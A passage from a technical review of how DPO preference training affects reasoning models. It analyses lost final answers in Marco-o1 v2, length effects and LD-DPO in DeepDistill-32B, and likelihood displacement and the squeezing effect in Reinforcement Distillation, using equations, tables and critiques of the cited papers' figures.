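| Instructions, English | 15.61% | 4.22% | 1.90% | 2.74% | 2.32% |
| Instructions, other languages | 15.40% | 1.99% | 2.22% | 1.82% | 1.93% |

The 0.08% for MATH at a weight of 1.5 is almost certainly a mistake, because the test has 500 problems and a single missing answer would be 0.2%. The figure may have been copied from the GSM8K row, where 0.08% is one problem in about 1,300, or it may be 8% written as the fraction 0.08, which would fit the values on either side.

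A weight of 0.5 gives most of the benefit, and the differences beyond that are small and irregular. Yin and colleagues chose 1.0, arguing that smaller weights leave some forgetting and larger ones weaken the preference training. The accuracy figures support this only modestly. On MATH, for instance, accuracy peaked at 50.0% with a weight of 0.5 and was between 48.0% and 48.6% at the other settings.

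It is also hard to judge how strong an SFT weight of 1.0 is. With beta at 0.1, DPO starts by raising the log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of at most 0.05. If the SFT loss sums over tokens, as in the formula above, its weight on that log-probability is at least twenty times as large, and the run is mostly further SFT. If it averages over a trace of 2,000 tokens, as many implementations do, its weight is only about a hundredth of DPO's at the start, although it remains constant while DPO's shrinks, and the run is mostly DPO. The paper gives too little detail to tell whether the loss is summed or averaged.

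The idea that the model forgets its SFT training comes from Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024). In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, they prove that running SFT and preference learning in sequence is suboptimal, because the model gradually forgets the first stage during the second, and they propose training on both objectives jointly. The large drop in missing answers is consistent with such forgetting.

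The effect of the SFT term is equally consistent with likelihood displacement. In the DPO runs of *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the reward for chosen responses stopped growing late in training while the reward for rejected ones fell sharply. An SFT term would counteract this even if the model had forgotten nothing. A simpler possibility is that the term gave the model practice at finishing short traces, since the chosen responses were now the shortest correct paths.

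Yin and colleagues don't report two results that would help separate these explanations. The first is the probability of the chosen traces before and after plain DPO. The second is the effect of applying the imitation loss only to old SFT examples that appear in none of the pairs. If forgetting were the cause, those examples should help about as much as the chosen responses do. An SFT term also doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. In *ECHO* (2026), it failed to prevent a different kind, in which the model's vocabulary shrinks.

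### Masking the shared prefix

Two paths from the same search tree can begin with the same words. In the paper's illustration, both responses open with "Alright, I need to break down this task", but one answers 23 cm and the other 28 cm. The last repair masks this shared opening so that its tokens don't contribute to the loss. Yin and colleagues expected this to focus training on the parts that differ.

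For the DPO loss, though, the mask should make no difference. Write $d_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token, and suppose the first $k$ tokens are the same in both responses. Then

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \sum_{t=1}^{k} (d_t - d_t) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{T_w} d^{\,w}_t - \sum_{t=k+1}^{T_l} d^{\,l}_t$$

The first sum is zero because the model is predicting the same tokens after the same text. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for the gradient. Conservative DPO depends on the same difference, so the mask doesn't change it either. The mask could still matter if it also covered the SFT term, which would then stop training the opening of the chosen response, or if the code averaged over tokens instead of summing them, because the shared tokens would no longer cancel when the two responses had different lengths.

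The results are mixed, as one might expect from a change that does little. Unanswered problems fell from 43 to 29 on MATH but rose from 19 to 23 on AIME and from 45 to 51 on Blocksworld. The Chinese and English rates stayed the same. If the mask affected only the preference loss, the last two runs effectively repeat the same training, so their differences give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Blocksworld accuracy, for example, rose from 8.6% to 12.6%.

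Text that the two responses share after they diverge is a more plausible source of harm, and a prefix mask does not cover it. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses a pair of responses that differ in one token in the middle and are identical after it. One DPO step will probably make both less likely, because their gradients are so similar. If the responses differ only in the last token, the step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

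Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on short therapy dialogues in which the chosen and rejected replies differed by only a few words. They found that DPO also shifted the tokens the two replies had in common, and that larger shifts were associated with more degenerate output, such as repetition. Their method reduces the weight of shared tokens in the rejected reply wherever they occur.

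This could matter for Marco-o1 v2, whose training traces came from templates. The search introduced every answer with the prompt "The answer is:", so correct and incorrect paths probably both contain that phrase near the end. DPO would raise the phrase's probability in correct paths and lower it in incorrect ones, in rather similar contexts. If the phrase lost probability overall, the model would reach an answer less often. Nobody has tested this on Marco-o1 v2, but it would directly explain how the preference pairs could lead to missing answers.

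### What DPO added in the end

With all four changes, the model performs about as well as it did before DPO. It scores 87.2% on GSM8K, against 87.4% after SFT, and 51.0% on MATH, against 51.4%. Its scores on Blocksworld (12.6% against 12.4%) and English instruction following (77.2% against 76.6%) are slightly higher, and its score for languages other than English and Chinese is unchanged at 79.1%. The largest gain, from 69.2% to 72.0% on Chinese instruction following, is about seven items if the test had 260, and could easily be due to chance.

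AIME accuracy fell from 15.0% to a reported 8.0%, although no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 8.0% (five would give 8.3%). The repair also did not fully fix the stopping problem, since the repaired model leaves 51 Blocksworld problems unanswered, compared with 9 after SFT.

Yin and colleagues also report that their best model solves 79.2% of MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 75.8% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They don't give this figure for the SFT model, so the gain may come entirely from SFT. The results show no clear benefit from DPO on any of these tests.

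Conservative DPO limits how strongly training pushes the model toward preferred responses, and the SFT term counteracts the side effects of that push, so both may have helped mainly by keeping the model close to its state before DPO. This explanation fits the shorter traces less well, because they changed only the data and left DPO at full strength. Missing answers on Chinese instruction following still fell from 92% to 31%.

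The effect of each repair alone is unknown because the team added them cumulatively, testing only five of the sixteen possible combinations. The SFT term might have prevented the whole collapse on the original pairs, or it might have worked only because the chosen traces were already short. Running each repair separately would settle that. It would also be useful to test plain DPO with a larger beta or fewer training steps. If that also restored the final answers, how far DPO moves the model from its starting point would matter more than any of the three explanations.

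## DeepDistill-32B: longer outputs without collapse

In May 2025, Tian and colleagues ran plain DPO on a reasoning model four times the size of Marco-o1 v2 and saw much milder effects. Outputs grew by a quarter and one of five test scores dropped sharply, but the others stayed about the same or improved. They also trained the same model with a version of DPO that corrects for length, so comparing the two runs is a fairly direct test of whether length sensitivity causes the damage.

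### Good and bad traces from the same teacher

DeepDistill-32B had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and R1 also wrote both responses in every DPO pair. Tian and colleagues chose 67,575 questions that R1 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Nearly three quarters were maths or code questions, and only 4,028 (6%) tested instruction following.

Chosen responses averaged 25,147 characters and rejected ones 22,663, a difference of 11%. The medians were further apart, at 19,510 and 16,235. Training made one pass through the data, with beta set to 0.1 and sequences limited to 32,000 tokens. At three or four characters per token, the average response is well within that limit.

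The limit matters because a model learns to finish from the ends of its training traces. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a popular implementation, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens, beyond which the software cuts off the text. A developer who kept this default would train on long traces missing their closing marker, final answer and end token.

### Scores and lengths

The table shows the model's results before DPO, after plain DPO and after length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO), the corrected version. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, and Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

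| Benchmark | Score before | Score, DPO | Score, LD-DPO | Tokens before | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 10,269 | 12,260 | 11,533 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 6,109 | 8,502 | 7,634 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.2% | 64.2% | 67.1% | 10,735 | 12,709 | 12,669 |
| IFEval | 72.8% | 59.7% | 74.5% | 1,073 | 1,363 | 1,307 |
| Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 3,181 | 4,361 | 4,080 |
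| Average | 71.6% | 70.9% | 74.9% | 6,273 | 7,839 | 7,445 |

Plain DPO lengthened outputs on every test, by 18% (LiveCodeBench) to 39% (GPQA-Diamond). The average score fell slightly, but only because of IFEval. Across the other four tests, the average rose from 71.3% to 73.7%.

The gain on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, so it could easily be chance. The loss on IFEval, which has about 540 prompts, is around 70 prompts. Extra length didn't go with lower scores in general. Outputs grew by almost the same proportion on GPQA-Diamond and Arena-Hard, yet the score barely moved on the first and rose by 7.5 points on the second. (Judge models tend to favour longer answers, which may account for some of that rise.)

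Tian and colleagues don't report how often DeepDistill-32B failed to give an answer. But 78.5% of its AIME responses were correct after plain DPO, so at most 21.5% can have lacked an answer. This rules out a collapse like that of Marco-o1 v2, which left 55% of AIME problems and over 90% of instruction-following prompts unanswered after DPO.

The average response length on IFEval limits how many responses can have run out of tokens. If a share $p$ of responses hit a budget of $B$ tokens, the average must be at least $pB$, so with a budget of 32,768 tokens and an average of 1,363, $p$ can't exceed 4.2%. The paper doesn't state the evaluation budget, but AIME outputs averaged 12,260 tokens, so the budget there was at least that large. If IFEval had the same budget, at most 11% of responses could have hit it, and only if all the others were empty. If the others kept their old average of 1,073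 tokens, the figure is below 3%. The score fell by 13 points, so most of the newly failed prompts probably received a response that ended normally but broke the instructions.

### Where length sensitivity comes from

Tian and colleagues attribute the IFEval loss to DPO's bias towards longer responses. They take their account of this bias from *Length Desensitization in Directed Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LD-DPO.

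Liu and colleagues start from how the DPO loss changes with the probability of each response. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and $s = \sigma(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$ for the weight on the update. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_w} = -\frac{\beta s}{P_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_l} = \frac{\beta s}{P_l}$$

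Ignoring the sign, the ratio of the two derivatives is $P_l / P_w$. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so when the chosen response is longer, $P_w$ is usually smaller than $P_l$ and the derivative with respect to $P_w$ is larger. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly favours raising the probability of long chosen responses.

The derivatives are correct, but they don't describe a training step. If a chosen response has 10,000 tokens and a rejected one has 8,000, both with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, their total log-probabilities are −3,000 and −2,400. The ratio of the derivatives is then $e^{600}$, a number with 261 digits. If updates had these proportions, the rejected response would have no effect on training.

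Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, and the probabilities change only as a result. The chain rule therefore brings in a second factor, the gradient of each probability with respect to the parameters. Since $\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta \log P$, this factor is itself proportional to the probability and cancels the division by $P$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta s\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

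Rafailov and colleagues derived this gradient in the original DPO paper. (The argument of $\sigma$ has the wrong sign in their appendix, which would give the largest updates to pairs that the model already separates well.) The gradient gives both responses in a pair the same weight, $\beta s$. At the start of training, $s$ is 0.5 for every pair, regardless of length, because DPO measures each response against the reference model.

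Length comes in through the two gradients inside the brackets, since each is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO counts every token in this sum equally, and proposes to change this. In the example, the chosen response contributes 10,000 terms and the rejected one 8,000. If all the terms are equally large and point the same way, the chosen side of the update is 1.25 times as large as the rejected side. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the ratio is about 1.12. Both ratios are far smaller than $e^{600}$.

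So DPO's sensitivity to length is at most roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A response does not get a larger update simply because its total probability is low, though other papers also claim this. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives larger updates for low-probability responses, and *InfoPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero. Both divide by the response's probability without accounting for the same factor in the numerator, which cancels it.

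The claim is partly true for single tokens. A low-probability token produces a larger gradient than a high-probability one, although the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a fixed upper limit. A trace with many low-probability tokens can therefore produce a larger update than an equally long trace of routine algebra.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes a related mistake when it states that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's log-probability than to the chosen one's. The derivatives with respect to these log-probabilities are $\beta s$ and $-\beta s$, which are equal in size. The asymmetry exists only for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves.

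### Longer chosen and longer rejected responses

Suppose the chosen trace has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one 8,000. Over the last 2,000 positions, DPO raises the probability of the chosen tokens, with no rejected tokens at the same positions to offset this. All but one of these tokens continue the response rather than end it. Training on many such pairs could teach the model to keep going where it would otherwise have stopped.

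If the rejected trace is longer, the last 2,000 positions contain only rejected tokens, which DPO makes less likely. This doesn't necessarily shorten outputs, because the model may produce other long text instead. Liu and colleagues therefore mainly blame pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

In their own experiments with ordinary chat models, plain DPO lengthened answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests, in all six setups, by 8% to 41%. But in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened answers on Arena-Hard from 1,254 to 921 tokens for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another.

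### How LD-DPO discounts the extra tokens

LD-DPO counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response in the pair and discounts the rest. If the shorter response has $T_p$ tokens, the modified log-probability of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_p} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t=T_p+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

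The setting $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the weight of the SFT term in Marco-o1 v2. At 1 the method is plain DPO, and at 0 the longer response's extra tokens don't count. Tian and colleagues used 0.3. At that setting, if the chosen response has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one has 8,000, the chosen response counts as 8,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 8,600 tokens, which reduces its length advantage from 25% to 7.5%.

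LD-DPO's discount always covers the end of the longer response, which in a reasoning trace probably includes the closing marker, the answer and the end token. If the chosen trace is longer, the discount weakens the training both to continue and to finish. It also weakens the training that lowers the end token's probability when the rejected trace is longer. This second effect might help a model to stop, though neither paper discusses it.

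An experiment by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggests that rejected responses matter more than the group's theory implies. They applied the discount only to longer chosen responses, only to longer rejected ones, or to both.

| Discount applied to | MT-Bench tokens | AlpacaEval 2 tokens | Arena-Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain DPO) | 323 | 393 | 560 |
| Chosen responses only | 302 | 352 | 526 |
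| Rejected responses only | 283 | 351 | 523 |
| Both | 247 | 308 | 485 |

Discounting long rejected responses shortened outputs by at least as much as discounting long chosen ones on all three tests, and by nearly twice as much on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. This suggests that long chosen responses were not the main cause of longer outputs.

### A difference in the printed loss

Tian and colleagues define the modified probability exactly as Liu and colleagues do, but in their loss they divide it by the ordinary probability under the reference model, which counts every token in full. The original derivation of LD-DPO doesn't include a loss, so it leaves open whether the discount should apply to the reference model too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the same software library as the DPO manual, also shows the discount only for the model in training.

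This could change the method considerably. If the discount applies to both models, every pair starts with a margin of zero, as in plain DPO. If it applies only to the model in training, the starting margin is

$$m_0 = \beta(1-\alpha)\,c\,(T_w - T_l)$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the two lengths and $c$ is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the extra tokens. Take $c$ = 0.3, beta at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.3. A chosen trace that is 2,000 tokens longer than the rejected one gives a starting margin of 42, and the weight on the update is less than one in a billion billion. Training would effectively skip that pair. If the rejected trace were 2,000 tokens longer, the margin would be −42 and the pair would get almost the maximum weight.

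As printed, the loss trains mostly on pairs in which the bad trace is longer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the code does this. If it does, LD-DPO's better results could come from this selection of pairs as much as from the discount on extra tokens.

### Length does not explain the IFEval loss

LD-DPO fixed the IFEval score but did little to shorten outputs. Average output across the five tests was 7,445 tokens, 19% longer than before training, and LD-DPO removed only a quarter of the increase that plain DPO had caused. In Liu and colleagues' chat models, by contrast, LD-DPO made AlpacaEval 2 answers shorter than before preference training.

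On IFEval, outputs averaged 1,363 tokens after plain DPO and 1,307 after LD-DPO, a difference of about 4%, but LD-DPO scored 14.8 points higher. LD-DPO's outputs were also 22% longer than the original model's, and it scored slightly higher than that model. An increase in average length therefore can't explain plain DPO's 13-point drop.

The reported average lengths appear to combine the reasoning trace with the answer, so they may not show where the extra tokens went. IFEval normally checks only the answer, so if plain DPO lengthened answers and LD-DPO lengthened mostly traces, only plain DPO would break more word limits. Separate lengths for traces and answers would show whether this happened.

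Formatting is another possibility. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes Ant Group's Ling language models, reports that responses did not follow formatting instructions well enough after DPO. The developers then ran another round of DPO on pairs with the same reasoning but different formatting, masking the rest of the text so that only the formatting counted towards the loss. The model's score on questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, rose from 57.1% to 63.7%. A preference dataset mostly of maths and code, like the one for DeepDistill-32B, could plausibly leave formatting errors uncorrected or make them worse.

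LD-DPO, like several of the repairs for Marco-o1 v2, may also have helped simply by training less strongly on each pair. Tian and colleagues tried only one value of beta, so we can't tell from their results whether this is so.

The low IFEval score may also have been a temporary dip. Tian and colleagues tested the model after every tenth of the training run and do not say which version the tables describe. The gap of 80 prompts is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but they report only one run per method, and a second run of plain DPO might have scored differently.

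### Penalising length directly

A length penalty existed before LD-DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. The chosen responses were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue dataset and 8% longer in the summary dataset. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data.

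An imbalance in token counts can't easily explain such a large increase from such a small difference. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, which is beta times a response's log-ratio. On the training pairs, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. The preference for length therefore appeared mainly on text unlike the training data, where the pairs could not correct it. DeepDistill-32B shows a milder version of the same pattern, with an 11% length difference in the pairs and a 25% increase in output length.

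Their remedy, R-DPO, adds the difference in length to the margin:

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \lambda(T_w - T_l)\big)$$

A pair whose chosen response is longer starts with a positive margin, so it gets a smaller update than a pair whose chosen response is shorter. If LD-DPO does not discount the reference model, its starting margin has the same form.

Smaller values of beta gave longer answers in these experiments, so raising beta is another way to control length, but a length penalty worked better. With beta at 0.05 and the penalty, answers were about as long as with beta at 0.5 and no penalty, and a judge model preferred them clearly more often.

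The penalty needs rescaling for reasoning traces. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 in one of their dialogue runs, where responses averaged about 80 tokens. At that value, a chosen trace 2,000 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a margin of 20, and training would give the pair almost no weight. If correct solutions to hard problems tend to be longer, the penalty would remove much of the useful data.

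Something like this may have happened at Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* describes an early experiment in which length-regularised DPO shortened outputs, but plain DPO performed better, particularly on maths and code. The Ling team suspects that hard problems in these areas need long solutions and that the regularisation weakened training on them. The report gives no scores or lengths for the comparison and doesn't specify the form of regularisation.

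LD-DPO did not cause the same loss of accuracy on DeepDistill-32B. Compared with plain DPO, it scored one point lower on AIME, which is less than a third of a problem, and 2.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench. However, its outputs were only 6% shorter on AIME and 0.3% shorter on LiveCodeBench, so the model had almost as much room to work through a hard problem.

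## Reinforcement Distillation: runs in which both responses lost probability

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability of the training traces in a reasoning model smaller than Marco-o1 v2. In several of their runs, they saw the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability rapidly while accuracy also fell, which they call collapse. Yin and colleagues did not report what happened to these probabilities when Marco-o1 v2 stopped answering.

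### Training on the teacher's mistakes

Developers who distil a reasoning model usually discard the teacher's wrong answers. Xu and colleagues designed Reinforcement Distillation (REDI) to use them. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 77,629 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1. After three passes, the model scored 76.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For 53,175 of the training problems, they also had an incorrect R1 trace, which they paired with the correct one. They then did one pass of preference training on these pairs, which took 1,661 steps.

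A trace counted as correct only if a language-model judge and a rule-based checker both accepted it, so the chosen traces should all contain an answer. The rejected traces may include some without an answer, because those would also fail the check. The team dropped pairs where either response exceeded 19,000 tokens.

### Beta, learning rate and collapse

Xu and colleagues ran DPO with three values of beta. The learning rate scales every parameter update. They lowered it as beta rose so that all three runs would start with steps of similar size.

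| Beta | Learning rate | Peak accuracy on MATH-500 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | about 80.9% | collapsed after the peak |
| 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ | about 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | $10^{-8}$ | about 78.3% | stable |

When the first run collapsed, the average log-probability per token dropped sharply for both chosen and rejected traces, and the update steps became much larger. If that average falls by 0.1 over a 10,000-token trace, the log-ratio is −1,000.

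A small beta lets the model drift this far. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 22, but at 0.001 the gap must reach 2,200. Spread over two traces of 10,000 tokens each, the larger gap is a change of about 10% in the probability of every token, compared with 0.1% for the smaller gap.

A larger beta may only delay the problem. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proves that, in a simplified setting with separate parameters for every response, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any nonzero probability. Nearly all the probability can then go to responses outside the training data. This is true for every beta, though beta affects how quickly training gets there.

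The three runs don't isolate the effect of beta, though, because their learning rates also differed. Xu and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. A smaller beta makes the gradients smaller, but the division cancels most of the difference, so the learning rate largely determines the size of each step. Xu and colleagues describe their plotted step size as the norm of the parameter update, which is hard to reconcile with learning rates a hundred times apart. If they instead multiplied the learning rate by the raw gradient, the run that collapsed took far larger steps than the other two, and its learning rate may have mattered more than its beta.

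The team's learning-rate sweeps allow a fairer comparison. The best rate was $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for both betas they swept. At that rate, the model peaked at about 82.3% with a beta of 0.001 and 81.2% with 0.01. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger beta makes training more stable but limits how good the model can get.

The evidence for that limit is weak. The two scores differ by between five and six problems out of 500, and each averages only four attempts per problem, which leaves an error of roughly half a point. Picking the best checkpoint on the test itself also inflates both peaks. When the team retested the model trained at 0.001 with 16 attempts per problem, it scored 81.3%.

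### How a chosen response loses probability

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. With learning rate $\eta$ and pair weight $s$, a plain gradient step on the DPO loss moves the parameters by $\eta\beta s\,(g_w - g_l)$. If the step is small, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) \;\text{ (chosen)}, \qquad \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big) \;\text{ (rejected)}$$

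$\|g_w\|^2$ measures how much the update directly raises the chosen response's log-probability. The overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 2.25 and the overlap is 1.2. In units of $\eta\beta s$, the chosen response's log-probability then changes by −0.2 and the rejected one's by −1.05, which is likelihood displacement.

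For a single pair, displacement requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. Otherwise, their overlap can't exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. A rejected trace can have a larger gradient because it is longer or contains more unlikely tokens.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that displacement can happen even with a single prompt and one-token responses. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector and the hidden vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's.

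This example uses an invented vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional vectors, which stay fixed for simplicity. "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, so the hidden vector moves in the direction (−3, 1) − (−4, −1) = (1, 2).

| Token | Vector | Score change per unit step | Probability before | Probability after half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 1) | −1 | 90% | 25% |
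| Never | (−4, −1) | −6 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (3, 2) | +7 | 5% | 75% |

"No" was 18 times as likely as "Never" before the step and about 220 times as likely after it, so the step succeeded by DPO's measure. But most of the probability went to "Yes", which appears in neither response. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes the large part they have in common, and the direction that remains happens to raise the probability of "Yes".

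Real models behave similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

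For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors at every position of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the same condition for displacement, expressed with hidden vectors instead of gradients. The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary chat preferences, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses gained probability in low-scoring groups, but lost more and more of it as the group's score rose.

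### Where the lost probability goes

The "No" and "Never" example depends on how the model represents particular words. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a more general tendency, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely token moves probability to the token the model already favours most, and other tokens can also lose probability.

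The cause is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a training step pushes down token $y$, and write $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$. With step size $k$, the scores $z_i$ change by

$$\Delta z_i = k\,p_i \;\text{ for } i \neq y, \qquad \Delta z_y = -k\,(1 - p_y)$$

The score of a likely token therefore rises more than the score of an unlikely one. Take four possible next tokens near the end of a reasoning trace, with $k = 1$ and "Perhaps" as the rejected token. (These numbers are invented too.)

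| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 69.6% |
| Closing marker | 25% | 20.4% |
| Thus | 13% | 9.4% |
| Perhaps | 2% | 0.5% |

"Perhaps" could lose at most two percentage points, but the step raised "Wait" by nearly ten, about half of them from the closing marker. After many such steps, the model might hardly ever choose the marker. But squeezing doesn't inherently lengthen outputs. If the closing marker had started at 60% and "Wait" at 25%, the same step would have made the model more likely to stop.

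The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If the two responses are identical up to that point, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token outside the pair. Squeezing therefore matters mainly after the responses diverge.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on chat models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and reworded versions of both all lost probability. That probability went to the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

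A further experiment tried to weaken the effect by including the rejected responses in SFT, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. The most probable tokens then gained less, and other responses lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, two judge models preferred the resulting model to one trained the usual way in 69% and 60% of comparisons, and it produced degenerate responses less often.

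The squeezing effect also occurs outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of incorrect samples makes the model's outputs less varied. It helps to separate squeezing from likelihood displacement, which is the chosen response's loss of probability. Squeezing is one account of where that probability goes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same phenomenon.

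Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose in *3D-Properties* that the probability instead disperses at random over responses outside the training data. Measurements by Xu and colleagues fit squeezing better. In a stable run with their own loss, the model's next-token predictions became more concentrated during roughly the first 500 steps. Tokens that had been likely after SFT tended to keep or gain probability, and unlikely ones tended to lose the most (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.56 for tokens that occurred at least ten times). These figures come from a handful of prompts, and the team didn't report the same analysis for a run that collapsed.

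### Why long reasoning traces may be exposed

R1 wrote both traces in every pair, so they probably share a lot of text, including the restated problem, the routine algebra, the "Wait" before a check and the format of the final answer. As with the answer phrase in Marco-o1 v2's templates, lowering the probability of this text in the rejected trace could also lower it in the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses predicted displacement, but similar wording alone did not. They measured similarity in wording by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

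Length adds to the exposure. Suppose the hidden vectors of both traces have roughly the same average, $m$. Then $H_w \approx T_w m$ and $H_l \approx T_l m$, and the similarity score becomes

$$T_w\,(T_l - T_w)\,\|m\|^2$$

The score is positive when the rejected trace is longer. For a chosen response of 80 tokens and a rejected one of 100, it is $1{,}600\,\|m\|^2$. For traces of 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, it is 16 million times $\|m\|^2$. The second score is ten thousand times larger, but the score only ranks pairs, so this doesn't mean displacement is ten thousand times worse. Razin and colleagues did find that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often the longer one.

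This may be another reason why shorter chosen traces left more MATH problems unanswered in Marco-o1 v2. They made the rejected traces relatively longer, which should increase displacement.

At first, the end of a trace is partly protected from losing probability, because the push on a trained token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. An end token that the model predicts with 99% confidence gets a push of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a token at 50%. The model is probably less certain about when to close its reasoning than about ending after a finished answer, so the decision to close the reasoning is probably less protected.

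Ren and Sutherland expect traces from other models to cause more squeezing, because the trained model usually assigns them lower probability. Yan and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 13-billion-parameter model. A judge model gave full marks to 32% of its solutions before DPO, 37% after DPO on pairs of its own responses, and 27% after DPO on pairs in which both responses came from elsewhere. Both kinds of pair slightly improved the results of a 33-billion-parameter model.

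Preference training can fail even when both responses in each pair come from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### SimPO and a smaller weight on rejected traces

Xu and colleagues also tried SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. Write $A_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/T_w$ for the chosen response's average and $A_l$ for the rejected one's. The loss is

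$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(A_w - A_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. Because of the averaging, a trace of 10,000 tokens counts for no more in total than one of 2,000. Beta is also on a different scale from DPO's. The team used values of 2 and 10, with $\gamma$ at half of beta.

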